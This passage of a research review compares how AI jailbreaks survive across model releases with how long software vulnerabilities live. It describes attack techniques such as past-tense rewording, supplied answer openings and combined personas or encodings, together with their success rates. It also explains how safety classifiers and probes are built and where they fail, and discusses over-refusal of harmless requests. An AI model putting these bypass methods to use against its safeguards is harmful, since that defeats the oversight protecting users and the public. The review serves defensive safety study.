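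The claim about LoRA hasn't held up. Lawrence Feng reported the effect under full fine-tuning as well in a July 2026 post, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*. Feng, Springer and colleagues then tuned the learning rate separately for each rank in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). The peak at middle ranks disappeared, and transfer fell steadily as rank rose. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time.

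Penalties on large weight changes also strengthened the effect, which suggests that LoRA matters because it constrains training. Full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more data than rank-2 LoRA to produce the effect. So Nief and colleagues were right that full fine-tuning on a modest data set shows little of it, but a developer who trains on very large amounts of model-written text may not be safe from it.

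The need for a shared base model has also turned out to be less strict. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) experimented with small base models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, including some from DataDecide, the collection behind the twin experiment. Training on number sequences passed preferences between models that differed in starting weights, pretraining data, size or architecture, but usually much more weakly than between models with the same base. Among Pythia models of 160 million parameters, 97% of students that shared the teacher's base model developed a stronger preference than any control, compared with 19% when both the starting weights and the data order differed. Among those successful students, the typical gain was 35 percentage points with the same base model and less than one point with a different one.

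When students learned from the teacher's probabilities, sharing a base model with the teacher gave no consistent advantage. But much of this transfer was fairly direct, because the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names. Transfer fell sharply when Tang and colleagues left these names out of the training objective.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that when an instruction such as "you love owls" shifts the teacher's internal activity in a certain direction, training on the teacher's outputs produces a similar shift in the student. The student can learn this shift even when its answers don't show the preference.

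The trait a student model picks up may also differ from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that in 75% of cases, some other trait increased more than the teacher's own, often a closely related one such as green instead of emerald. If weaknesses transfer the same way, testing the student with the exact prompts that broke the teacher could miss what it inherited. But these follow-up studies measured preferences for things like animals and colors, and whether susceptibility to a jailbreak can transfer this way remains untested.

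### Which explanation fits which result

| Result | Explanation it supports | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers make jailbreaks transfer better (Angell and colleagues) | Copied weaknesses, weakly | Measured from student to teacher |
| Gemma becomes less safe than before and than its teacher (Zhang and colleagues) | Erased safeguards | No prompt-by-prompt comparison |
| Simple refusals work better than detailed answers (Zhang and colleagues) | Failure to copy safeguards | Students may just refuse more |
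| Harmless data weakens refusals without a teacher (Budathoki and colleagues) | Erased safeguards | Llama lost more with a teacher |
| A backdoor passes through probabilities (Mansurov and colleagues) | Copied weaknesses, for rare behaviors | Planted refusals, not jailbreaks |
| Preferences pass through unrelated numbers (Cloud and colleagues) | Copied weaknesses, for broad traits | Jailbreaks untested |

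The evidence is strongest for erasure, but only a student that already refuses harmful requests can lose those refusals, so the risk is mainly in distilling into an existing chat model. A new base model has no trained refusals to lose. If it learns to refuse from an older model's answers, as Olmo 3 did from R1's, it could copy the teacher's gaps or fail to learn some of the teacher's safeguards. None of these experiments taught a base model to refuse and then compared its failures with its teacher's.

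## How known weaknesses are repaired and why repairs fall short

Some weaknesses reach a new model because nobody has noticed them, but many jailbreaks are well known, and developers try to repair them. They can retrain the model on examples of the attack, or they can leave the model unchanged and add or update an external classifier.

### One jailbreak from report to repair

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Whenever a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in Fable 5's place. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon soon bypassed these safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government placed export controls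 on the model on 12 June. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The 99% figure is Anthropic's own, and Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026) repeats it without citing an independent test. The figure measures performance on one technique, not on variations of it. Government testers called the safeguards "extraordinarily strong", but by Anthropic's account they meant the old ones as well as the new, so their verdict doesn't show how much the repair achieved.

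Anthropic considers the jailbreak minor. Its classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and Anthropic believes the Amazon technique only got requests within that margin past them. The company is also drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak scores higher if it takes the attacker further beyond existing tools, works for more kinds of task, and is easier to use and find. The scale helps developers decide what to fix first, but it could also encourage narrow repairs, because a technique that works for only one task scores low even if small changes would make it work for others.

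### Retraining the model on the attack

Ordinary refusal training can generalize surprisingly little beyond its examples, which partly determines how far retraining generalizes. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used a language model to rephrase 100 harmful requests in the past tense. They tried up to 20 rephrasings of each and counted the attack as successful if any reply was harmful. The attack success rate rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% on GPT-4o, and from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the future tense, the rates were 61% and 5%, so a model can resist one simple rewording much better than another.

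The researchers then tried to repair the weakness in GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fine-tuned it on 394 past-tense requests, each paired with a refusal, and on varying numbers of ordinary conversations. They tested it on 50 harmful requests that were not in its training data. To measure over-refusal, they also tested how often it refused 100 borderline but harmless requests about the same subjects. The numbers of conversations below are calculated from the proportions in the paper.

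| Ordinary conversations added to the 394 refusals | Attack success rate | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 74% | 3% |
| About 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| About 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| About 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| About 900 | 0% | 61% |

The repair generalized easily to new subjects, since the test requests differed from the training ones. But the models that resisted almost every attack also refused 22% to 61% of the harmless requests, so they had probably learned to refuse based on the subject as well as the rewording. With the best compromise, a quarter of the attacks still succeeded. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect more data to improve the trade-off, which seems likely because they used only a few hundred refusals.

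The experiment doesn't test whether learning to refuse one technique helps against others, but results elsewhere in the paper suggest that it may not help much. One model, R2D2, had been adversarially trained against optimized character strings, yet the past-tense attack succeeded on it 98% of the time, although direct requests also succeeded unusually often, at 23%.

The other result compares OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with its newer GPT-4o. Strings optimized on an older open model worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% of requests to GPT-4o. With the same judge, rewording requests in the past tense also worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but on 65% to GPT-4o. So the newer model resisted the published attack almost completely but was more vulnerable to one that nobody had yet published. OpenAI hasn't explained why GPT-4o resists the strings better, and retraining on such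 strings may not be the reason.

Some known jailbreaks survive because the developer doesn't seem to have repaired them. In May 2026 the nonprofit research group FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and found that a public jailbreak written for its predecessor worked without changes. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that attacks needing little skill succeeded 98–100% of the time in every area of misuse tested. The old prompt worked even though DeepSeek had pretrained V4 from scratch. This may be because V4's post-training closely followed that of V3.2, and the attack may also be of a general kind that works on many models.

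### How other training weakens a repair

The table above also shows that a repair weakens as other training data grows. All four retrained models learned from the same 394 refusals, but the share of attacks that succeeded rose from zero with 900 ordinary conversations in the mix to about a quarter with 19,300. Post-training for a full chat model uses far more data (Olmo 3's largest model had 2.25 million fine-tuning examples), so a few hundred examples of a new attack could easily have too little effect.

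Later training can also weaken a repair. Budathoki and colleagues found that fine-tuning on even harmless data weakened refusals, and the Tülu 3 models became less safe in the later stages of their post-training. Those stages improve the model's other skills, so developers can't easily skip them.

None of these studies repaired a model against one particular attack and then tracked whether the repair survived later training. A repair trained on a few hundred examples is probably more fragile than a model's general refusal of plainly harmful requests, which safety data covers thoroughly. A developer who tests a repair only when it is made could therefore release a model in which later training has partly undone it.

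The repair also exists only in the weights of the model that received it. If the next model starts from a new base, or from a copy of the old base saved before the repair, the developer has to teach the refusals again. That is easy if the training examples are in the standard safety data, but if an engineer added them in a hurry to fix one release, the next team may not know they exist.

### Repairing a classifier from one example

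A developer can avoid some of these problems by training a separate classifier to recognize the attack. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how few examples this requires, using six attack strategies that included role-play-like scenarios, ciphers and long conversations that gradually approach a forbidden subject. For each strategy, the defender saw as few as one successful jailbreak. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations of it aimed at other harmful requests, a step the researchers call proliferation.

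Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using these imitations. The most effective was to fine-tune an input classifier, Llama Guard 2, on them together with harmless prompts. Across three protected models (GPT-4o, a Llama and a Mistral), this reduced the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by 99.6% on average. It reduced the success rate of altered versions that the defender hadn't seen, such as the same strategy with a different encoding, by 93.6%. The altered attacks therefore retained 6.4% of their original success rate, about 16 times the 0.4% retained by attacks of the same kind.

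Another method had a language model write text patterns that matched the jailbreaks. It cut the success rate of attacks of the same kind more than 15-fold, but lost much more of its effect on altered versions. The classifier also benefited greatly from variety in its training examples. Attacks of both kinds together succeeded about 12% of the time without the imitations and 1.3% of the time with all 1,000 per strategy.

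These results are encouraging, but the researchers prepared the altered attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker could keep probing the updated classifier. They acknowledge that attackers who know how the defense works might design attacks around it. The repair barely increased refusals of harmless prompts, but that test used WildChat, the same collection of conversations that had supplied harmless training examples. The approach also assumes that the developer discovers a jailbreak before it does serious harm, and for some kinds of misuse, a single successful answer may be enough to cause that harm.

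### Anthropic's classifiers and their successors

Anthropic has published the most detailed record of how such defenses develop. Its original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier to check the user's input and another to check the model's output. Both were trained on examples that a language model wrote from a "constitution", a set of rules about which content to allow or block. When a new threat appears, the developer can rewrite the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the protected model. The system refused 0.38% of requests in ordinary use and added 23% to computing costs.

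*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two gaps found in further testing. The input classifier could miss a harmful request scattered in pieces through a longer text. The output classifier checked answers without seeing the question, so it could miss an answer whose meaning depended on the question. Anthropic's researchers therefore built an "exchange classifier" that judges each part of the answer together with the conversation before it. They then reduced the computation the system needed, first by sending only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier and then by adding a probe that reads the protected model's internal activity.

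Paid testers tried to make each system answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Ordinary requests refused |
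|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe with exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is much clearer than the gain in robustness. At the oldest system's rate of 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000, testers would have expected to find about 3.7 in the newest system, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer systems together had 8, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate, so judging answers in context probably helps. The researchers also changed the questions and payments between rounds, which makes small differences harder to interpret.

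In more than 1,700 hours of work, paid testers found no attack that got the newest system to answer all eight questions in that much detail. Paid testers found no such attack on the two-stage system either, but experts outside the paid program broke it with considerable effort and automated tools. AISI's automated technique can also break the best-defended systems.

### What a classifier carries to the next model

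An external classifier can guard any model, so Cunningham and colleagues didn't need to use the same model throughout their comparison. They used Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the older classifiers and Claude Opus 4 with the exchange classifier. They didn't think this difference mattered much, because earlier work had found that the system's resistance to attack depended mainly on the classifier.

If that is right, a gap in the classifier also matters more than which model it protects. An attack that got past the old input and output classifiers could have worked on every model they protected. The models would look as if they had inherited a weakness from one another, although their own weaknesses might be quite different. But one update to the classifier could close the gap for all of them.

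A classifier can also tend to fail on the same inputs as the model it guards, which makes it less useful as a second layer of defense. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, input filters blocked 78% of the direct harmful requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones. The models had much the same weakness, and the past-tense attack succeeded on 84% of requests to o1-mini and 78% of requests to o1-preview. The filters and models may have learned from similar examples of harm.

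The probe helps with this problem, but a developer can't simply move it to the next model. A probe is a small formula that takes the numbers inside the protected model as it writes and estimates the chance that the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(Wᵀψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of internal activity values, W gives each value a weight, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Because the model has already computed ψ, the probe costs almost nothing. By the researchers' estimates for Google's Gemma 3, it needs about 20,000 times less computation per token than a small separate model. When the probe's score is high enough, the exchange also goes to the classifier, and the final score combines the two before conversion to a probability:

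final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe and a classifier agreed less in their scores than two classifiers did. This made the probe and classifier more likely to catch each other's mistakes, and together they let fewer attacks through than either did alone. But the probe's parameters, W and b, are fitted to one network. A new pretraining run produces different internal values, so the developer has to train a new probe. Only part of the newest system therefore carries over to a new model, and a developer who replaces the model can't assume that last year's test results still hold.

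### The cost to harmless users

The 0.05% refusal rate, or one request in 2,000, is an average over all traffic. Most people never ask about viruses or toxins, so the rate can be this low even if biologists are refused often. At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all questions about biology because Anthropic's classifiers couldn't yet separate harmless uses from dangerous ones precisely enough.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier, asked experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. This cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company says the new classifier still generally blocks harmful and dual-use research, but gives no figures on whether it is easier to jailbreak. Even after the update, professional biologists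 and drug developers couldn't use the model for much of their work.

Cybersecurity safeguards also affect work outside cybersecurity. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, have the same weights, but Mythos has fewer safeguards, so a difference in their scores shows the safeguards' effect. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), the blogger paddo points out that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, because its cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cyberattacks.

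A developer can make any safeguard look better by having the model refuse more requests, so a jailbreak score means little without a measure of how often the model refuses harmless ones. *Toward a safer future* (2026), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, introduces a safety index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The index includes a test of whether refusals hold up under common attacks.

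### How much comes from investment

In July 2026, FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* compared the defenses of four leading developers. The testers built attacks from 67 components, such as personas and encodings, mostly adapted from public sources. They wrote new versions because they expected that developers had patched the exact prompts in circulation but that the underlying techniques would still work. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red teamer chose, on requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. The costs below are for finding one universal jailbreak by random search.

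| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

FAR.AI credits the two strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defenses. Anthropic deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced several layers of defense with ChatGPT Agent that July. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) adds that every weakness the testers found belongs to a known class of attack that already has defenses. If so, the weaker models lacked protection that their developers could have built.

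Other evidence supports this explanation. The previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks in the same test, so whatever protects these companies' models carries over between versions. General ability seems to matter much less. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a difficult science test accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), according to the summary of Davies' talk.

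The Grok results also look like the effect of targeted work. The expert attacks included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In every other area, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. A general improvement would probably have helped in more than one area. Under random search, Grok 4.5 also had more universal jailbreaks overall than Grok 4.3.

Still, nobody has measured what the four companies spent, and four developers are too few to separate the effect of spending from that of other differences, such as how many harmless requests each company is willing to block. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July, when the model was still refusing almost all biology questions, and the leaderboard doesn't count over-refusal. Over-refusal can't fully explain Anthropic's result, because Opus 4.8 did equally well with a smaller safety margin. But some of the gap between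 companies may reflect a greater willingness to inconvenience users rather than better engineering.

The leaderboard also leaves out attacks that adapt to the target's responses. AISI, which does use them, repeatedly broke GPT-5.6 before its launch. So the test shows which developers have dealt with common, public techniques, and two of the four hadn't. Investment in known defenses probably explains most of that difference, but it may explain less about how well the best-defended models resist a determined expert.

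Later figures suggest that a gap between developers remains, at least in one area. On Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons has a 5.7% chance of breaking Google's Gemini 4 Neon, compared with 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models date from November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker making 20 of them would succeed at least once about 69% of the time on the Google model and 25% on the OpenAI one. These figures come from a different test, so they don't show whether Google has improved since July.

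### Old versions and open weights

Repairing the newest model does not fix older models that people can still use. When Anthropic checked Amazon's report, every model it tested, including the company's own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. Anthropic reasonably took this as evidence that the jailbreak gave attackers little they didn't already have. The result also means that blocking the technique on Fable 5 alone did little to stop anyone willing to use another model.

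A new model's defenses can include older models. Fable 5's classifiers first sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8, and later sent biology requests to Opus 5. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. The fallback is less capable, so any help it gives an attacker should be less dangerous, but the system can still keep the older model's weaknesses.

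The arrangement also makes outside tests harder to interpret. Several organizations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one programming benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A tester who didn't notice the switch could record the old model's failures as the new one's.

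A company that runs its own models can put an updated classifier in front of every version, or withdraw an old version altogether. Withdrawing it may break products that customers have built on it, which gives the company a commercial reason to wait. A developer that releases open weights can do neither, because anyone who has downloaded the model can run it without a classifier or train its refusals away, and the developer can't recall the copies. AISI found in its tests that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones, according to the summary of Davies' talk.

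Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is one of the strongest open-weight models. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that it gave harmful help on only 0.3% of direct requests, but on up to 99.4% when the researchers supplied the opening of its answer. Qi and colleagues described this weakness of shallow refusals in 2024. A service that runs the model can forbid users to write the start of its answers, but someone running a private copy can ignore that rule. Moonshot could train its next model to recover from a harmful opening, but the copies of K3.1 Pro already in circulation would remain vulnerable. Models that other people have fine-tuned from those copies would probably remain vulnerable too, since Tan and colleagues found that fine-tuned models tend to inherit the original's weaknesses.

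## How long software vulnerabilities live and why

Software developers have patched security flaws for decades. They keep a dated record of almost every change to their code, which researchers have used to measure how long flaws survive and how often repairs fail. Jailbreaks have no comparable record, so the software figures are the nearest thing to a baseline, if models and code are similar enough to compare.

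### Measuring a lifetime

A vulnerability's lifetime runs from the change that introduced it to the change that repaired it. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, measure it between commits, the dated changes that a version control system such as Git stores. If several commits introduced or repaired a flaw, they count from the first introduction to the last repair. This excludes the time users take to install the repair, so attackers can often exploit a flaw for longer than its lifetime.

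The introduction date is the hard part. Git can show which commit last changed a given line, so researchers take the lines that a repair altered and trace them back. The lines often lead to several commits. Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, used the most recent one, which gives a minimum lifetime. Alexopoulos and colleagues average the dates instead:

estimated introduction date = Σ bᵢdᵢ / Σ bᵢ

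Here dᵢ is the date of commit i and bᵢ is the number of lines that lead to it. If three lines lead to a commit made 1,000 days before the repair and one line leads to a commit made 200 days before it, the minimum is 200 days and the weighted average is 800 days.

Alexopoulos and colleagues checked both methods on 1,171 flaws whose origins other people had already traced. The minimum was too short by 347 days on average, and their own estimate was too long by 117. The errors in their estimate had a standard deviation of more than 900 days across individual flaws, so the method is only useful for averages. Assigning each flaw a single starting point is also partly a convention. Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues (2023) found in *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* that introducing a vulnerability takes at least four commits on average.

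Undiscovered flaws cause a more serious bias. Researchers can measure a flaw's lifetime only after someone has found it, so the flaws that will last longest are missing from the data. The bias is greatest for recent code. In a two-year-old program, every repaired flaw lived for less than two years, however long the others survive.

### What the main studies found

Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006) traced 140 flaws reported over 7.5 years and 15 versions of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. Of these flaws, 87 (62%) were already in the first version studied. The old code held most of the flaws because it made up most of the system, not because it was unusually bad. At least 61% of the lines in the last version had not changed since the first.

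Half of those 87 flaws took at least 2.6 years to find. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate that only 67.6% of the first version's flaws had been found by the end of the study, which implies about 129 in total. The study's count of known flaws reached half of that total between four and four and a half years after the release. If the model is right, including the undiscovered flaws raises the median from 2.6 years to more than four.

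Ozment and Schechter's study of OpenBSD was partly an answer to Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, which argued that the data didn't rule out a constant rate of discovery over long periods. If the rate were constant, patching would hardly reduce the supply of flaws. Reports of flaws from the first version of OpenBSD fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure how hard people were looking, so some of the fall may reflect less effort. But *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years, added the Firefox browser and found that both became less vulnerable with time. It also found that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from removing old flaws.

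*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examines flaws that most studies miss. A private group had found them, written exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) and kept many of them secret. For 127 exploits, the study measured the time from private discovery to public disclosure. Many were still secret when the study ended, so it used survival analysis, which counts each of these as having lasted at least until then without assuming when it will end. The estimated mean was 6.9 years. A quarter of the exploits lasted 1.5 years or less, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. The underlying flaws lasted longer than this, because they had been in the code for some time before the group found them.

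| Study | Period measured | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment and Schechter | First version studied to report or repair | 87 flaws in OpenBSD | Median at least 2.6 years |
| Li and Paxson | Latest earlier change to the faulty code, to repair | 3,094 flaws in 682 projects | A third over 3 years, as a minimum |
| Ablon and Bogart | Private discovery to disclosure | 127 exploits | Mean 6.9 years, median 5.1 |
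| Alexopoulos and colleagues | Estimated introduction to repair | 5,436 flaws in 11 projects | Mean 4.1 years, median 3.0 |

Average lifetimes vary widely between projects. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that flaws lasted an average of 2.1 years in Chromium, the code behind the Chrome browser, and 7.1 years in the encryption library OpenSSL. The kind of flaw seems to matter less. Li and Paxson found that memory errors lasted much longer than typical website flaws, but Alexopoulos and colleagues found no significant difference between kinds within Linux, Chromium or Firefox. The gap Li and Paxson found may arise because some projects have more of one kind of flaw. Severity had almost no correlation with lifetime in Li and Paxson's data (−0.06).

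### The exponential model

The usual model of these lifetimes is exponential:

S(t) = exp(−t/L)

In this model, the share of flaws that survive for at least t years is S(t) = exp(−t/L), where L is the mean lifetime. If L is four years, about 78% of flaws survive their first year, 61% survive two years and 29% survive five. Half are gone after L × ln 2, or 2.8 years. The risk of repair is assumed to be constant, so a flaw that has lasted ten years has the same 22% chance of repair in the next year as a new one.

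Google (2024) based its security strategy for memory-safety flaws on this model. These flaws are errors in how a program uses memory, and languages such as Rust largely prevent them. If old code keeps losing flaws at a steady rate, developers can leave most of it alone and concentrate on not adding new ones. Under the model, new code has exp(5/L) times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code, where L is the mean lifetime of a flaw in years. That is 3.4 times with the mean lifetime found by Alexopoulos and colleagues, and 7.4 times with a mean of 2.5 years, which is closer to Google's experience.

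Android's developers began writing new code in safer languages around 2019. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities that year to 24% in 2024, although most of the code was still in the older languages. The share dropped below 20% in 2025 (Vander Stoep, 2025, *Rust in Android*). Google was also making the old code safer during these years, so natural decay can't account for the whole decline.

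The model fits Alexopoulos and colleagues' data up to about 5,000 days, which covers 98% of the flaws. It predicts a median lifetime of 1,041 days, and the actual median is 1,078. It also fits Ablon and Bogart's exploits reasonably well, with a predicted median of 4.8 years against an observed 5.1.

Other data fit the exponential model less well. Ozment and Schechter tried seven models on OpenBSD, and only a logarithmic one was acceptable; the exponential models failed. Slashdot's *How Long Does It Take to Fix Linux Kernel Bugs?* summarizes an analysis of Linux bugs of all kinds, not only security flaws, up to January 2026. The mean lifetime was 2.1 years, for which an exponential model predicts a median of about 1.5 years, but the actual median was 0.7 years. *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (2025) found roughly exponential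 lifetimes in two collections of bugs, but with a spike of same-day repairs that the curve doesn't capture.

A likely reason is that some flaws are much easier to find than others. As an invented example, suppose half of all flaws have a mean lifetime of six months and the other half four years. About 54% disappear in the first year but only 32% of the remainder in the second, because most of the survivors are hard to find. A single exponential would overestimate how quickly these survivors disappear.

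The good fits also come mostly from flaws that someone eventually found, so they don't show that undiscovered flaws are disappearing at the same rate. Google's comparison of old and new code assumes that they are.

### What better search tools change

A new search tool should first raise the average lifetime of repaired flaws, because it uncovers old ones, and then lower it. Alexopoulos and colleagues found neither the rise nor the fall after Linux developers adopted modern fuzzing, which automatically tests a program with huge numbers of altered inputs. New fuzzing methods kept finding old flaws in already-fuzzed code. A fuzzer found two of the five longest-lived flaws in the hand-traced data, both in Linux's USB drivers and each about 13 years old.

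These tools now include AI. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) studies Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for finding software flaws with AI, and cites earlier flaws that AI tools found in OpenSSL and the SQLite database engine. Outsiders can't see when a flaw entered the code of a closed-source product, so the study identifies long-lived flaws in these products by counting how many releases contain each one.

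Repair has not sped up in the same way. The Zero Day Initiative passes reports of flaws to software companies. *SoK* (2026) sampled 1,417 of the initiative's advisories and found that the median wait for a repair was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Google's Chrome team took 16 to 26 days to fix flaws when the report named an AI system as the finder. But most flaws that finders report in bulk remain unfixed.

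A hundred days is a small part of a four-year lifetime, so a typical software flaw has probably spent most of its life hidden rather than awaiting repair. Some jailbreaks, by contrast, keep working on new models long after publication, as supplied openings did on Kimi K3.1 Pro. The exponential model mostly describes how long flaws stay hidden, so it can't explain much about publicly known attacks, which are more like failed software repairs.

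### Incomplete and lost repairs

Li and Paxson looked for flaws that had needed more than one fix and examined 50 of them by hand. From this sample, they estimate that about 7% of security fixes left the flaw partly open and about 5% caused a new error. The true figures are probably higher, since they could detect a second fix only if its description mentioned the flaw or the first fix. Incomplete fixes typically stayed incomplete for half a year.

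*Security Fix Dynamics* (2026) found that in the Linux kernel, the expected number of follow-up repairs grows with the size of the original repair to the power of 0.7, so a repair ten times as large needs about five times as many follow-ups. Follow-ups accumulate logarithmically, with roughly as many appearing between days 100 and 1,000 as between days 10 and 100. A repair that has held for three months may still turn out to be incomplete.

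Attackers exploit incomplete patches by using variants, which are flaws closely related to one the developer has already patched. Google's Project Zero, a team that studies previously unknown flaws, counted 18 that attackers had exploited in the first half of 2022, at least nine of which were variants of patched flaws. In some cases the patch had blocked the earlier attack's path but left the underlying error in place. This count doesn't measure how often patches fail, because attackers pick out the ones that do.

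A later change can also undo a complete repair. In 2006 the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, fixed a flaw in how it handled interrupted logins. In 2020 a change to the code that writes its logs accidentally removed the protection, and nobody noticed until 2024. The flaw then received a new identifier, so a study that counts by identifier would treat it as a new flaw that lasted under four years.

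Flaws can disappear by accident too. Of the 207 exploits in Ablon and Bogart's full collection, 21 stopped working on current versions because developers had rewritten the code, apparently without knowing about the flaw. Alexopoulos and colleagues describe a Linux flaw that a routine cleanup removed after about a year. A new feature brought it back six months later, and developers fixed it as a security problem only after that.

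### Where models resemble software

Like old code, a reused base model carries its weak points into the next release. Most of OpenBSD's flaws came from code that its developers had kept, and in the twin experiment, two chat models built on one base model had nearly the same weak points. A new pretraining run is more like a rewrite, which can remove a weakness nobody knew about or introduce another.

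Old code gets safer only because each repair stays in the code that the next version uses. A saved base model contains none of the repairs from later post-training, so it does not get safer with age. The collection of attacks and training examples around it can improve over time, if the developer keeps them.

Variants resemble reworded attacks because a patch that blocks one path to an error is much like training a model to refuse one phrasing of a harmful request. The software figures probably understate the problem for models, since a programmer who understands the underlying error can often remove it completely, while someone retraining a model can only add examples and test whether the refusals generalize.

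Ablon and Bogart also found 13 exploits they call immortal because the exploits work on products whose makers no longer issue updates. Downloaded copies of an open-weight model are in the same position from the day of release.

### Where the comparison fails

The biggest difference is that a model has no faulty line of code to fix, because its response to a jailbreak depends on billions of weights at once. In software, the median security repair in Li and Paxson's data changed only seven lines, and 59% of repairs stayed within a single function. Most of a model's weights may differ from one version to the next, and nobody can tell from them which change made a refusal fail. Measurements such as the refusal direction can link a weakness to part of a model's internal activity, but they don't identify the training step that caused it, so researchers can't trace a jailbreak to its origin the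 way they trace a software flaw to a commit.

Software flaws can have several causes too, as the four commits Iannone and colleagues describe show, but each commit is a small change that a person can read, undo and test separately. Undoing one part of a model's training usually means training the model again, and a new pretraining run would also change its other weak points.

The second difficulty is that models don't respond the same way every time. Most software flaws can be exploited reliably under the right conditions. Some depend on exact timing, as the OpenSSH flaw did, but even then a programmer can point to the error. A jailbreak has only a success rate, so someone has to decide how low the rate must fall before the weakness counts as repaired. Suppose an update cuts an attack's success rate from 40% to 4%. With a cutoff of 5%, the weakness counts as repaired, but an attacker who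 makes 20 independent attempts has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

Time also works differently. Developers can repair code on any day, but a model's weights stay fixed until the developer replaces them. It makes more sense to count releases than years. If each release has the same chance h of stopping an attack, the share that survives n releases is

S(n) = (1 − h)ⁿ

If each release has a 30% chance (h) of stopping a given attack, about 34% of attacks survive three releases. Three releases could take six months or three years, depending on the developer. h probably varies between releases, because a release built on an old base model should stop fewer attacks than one built on a new base model. Developers can also update external classifiers between releases, which further complicates measuring survival by release.

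### Data for a jailbreak lifetime

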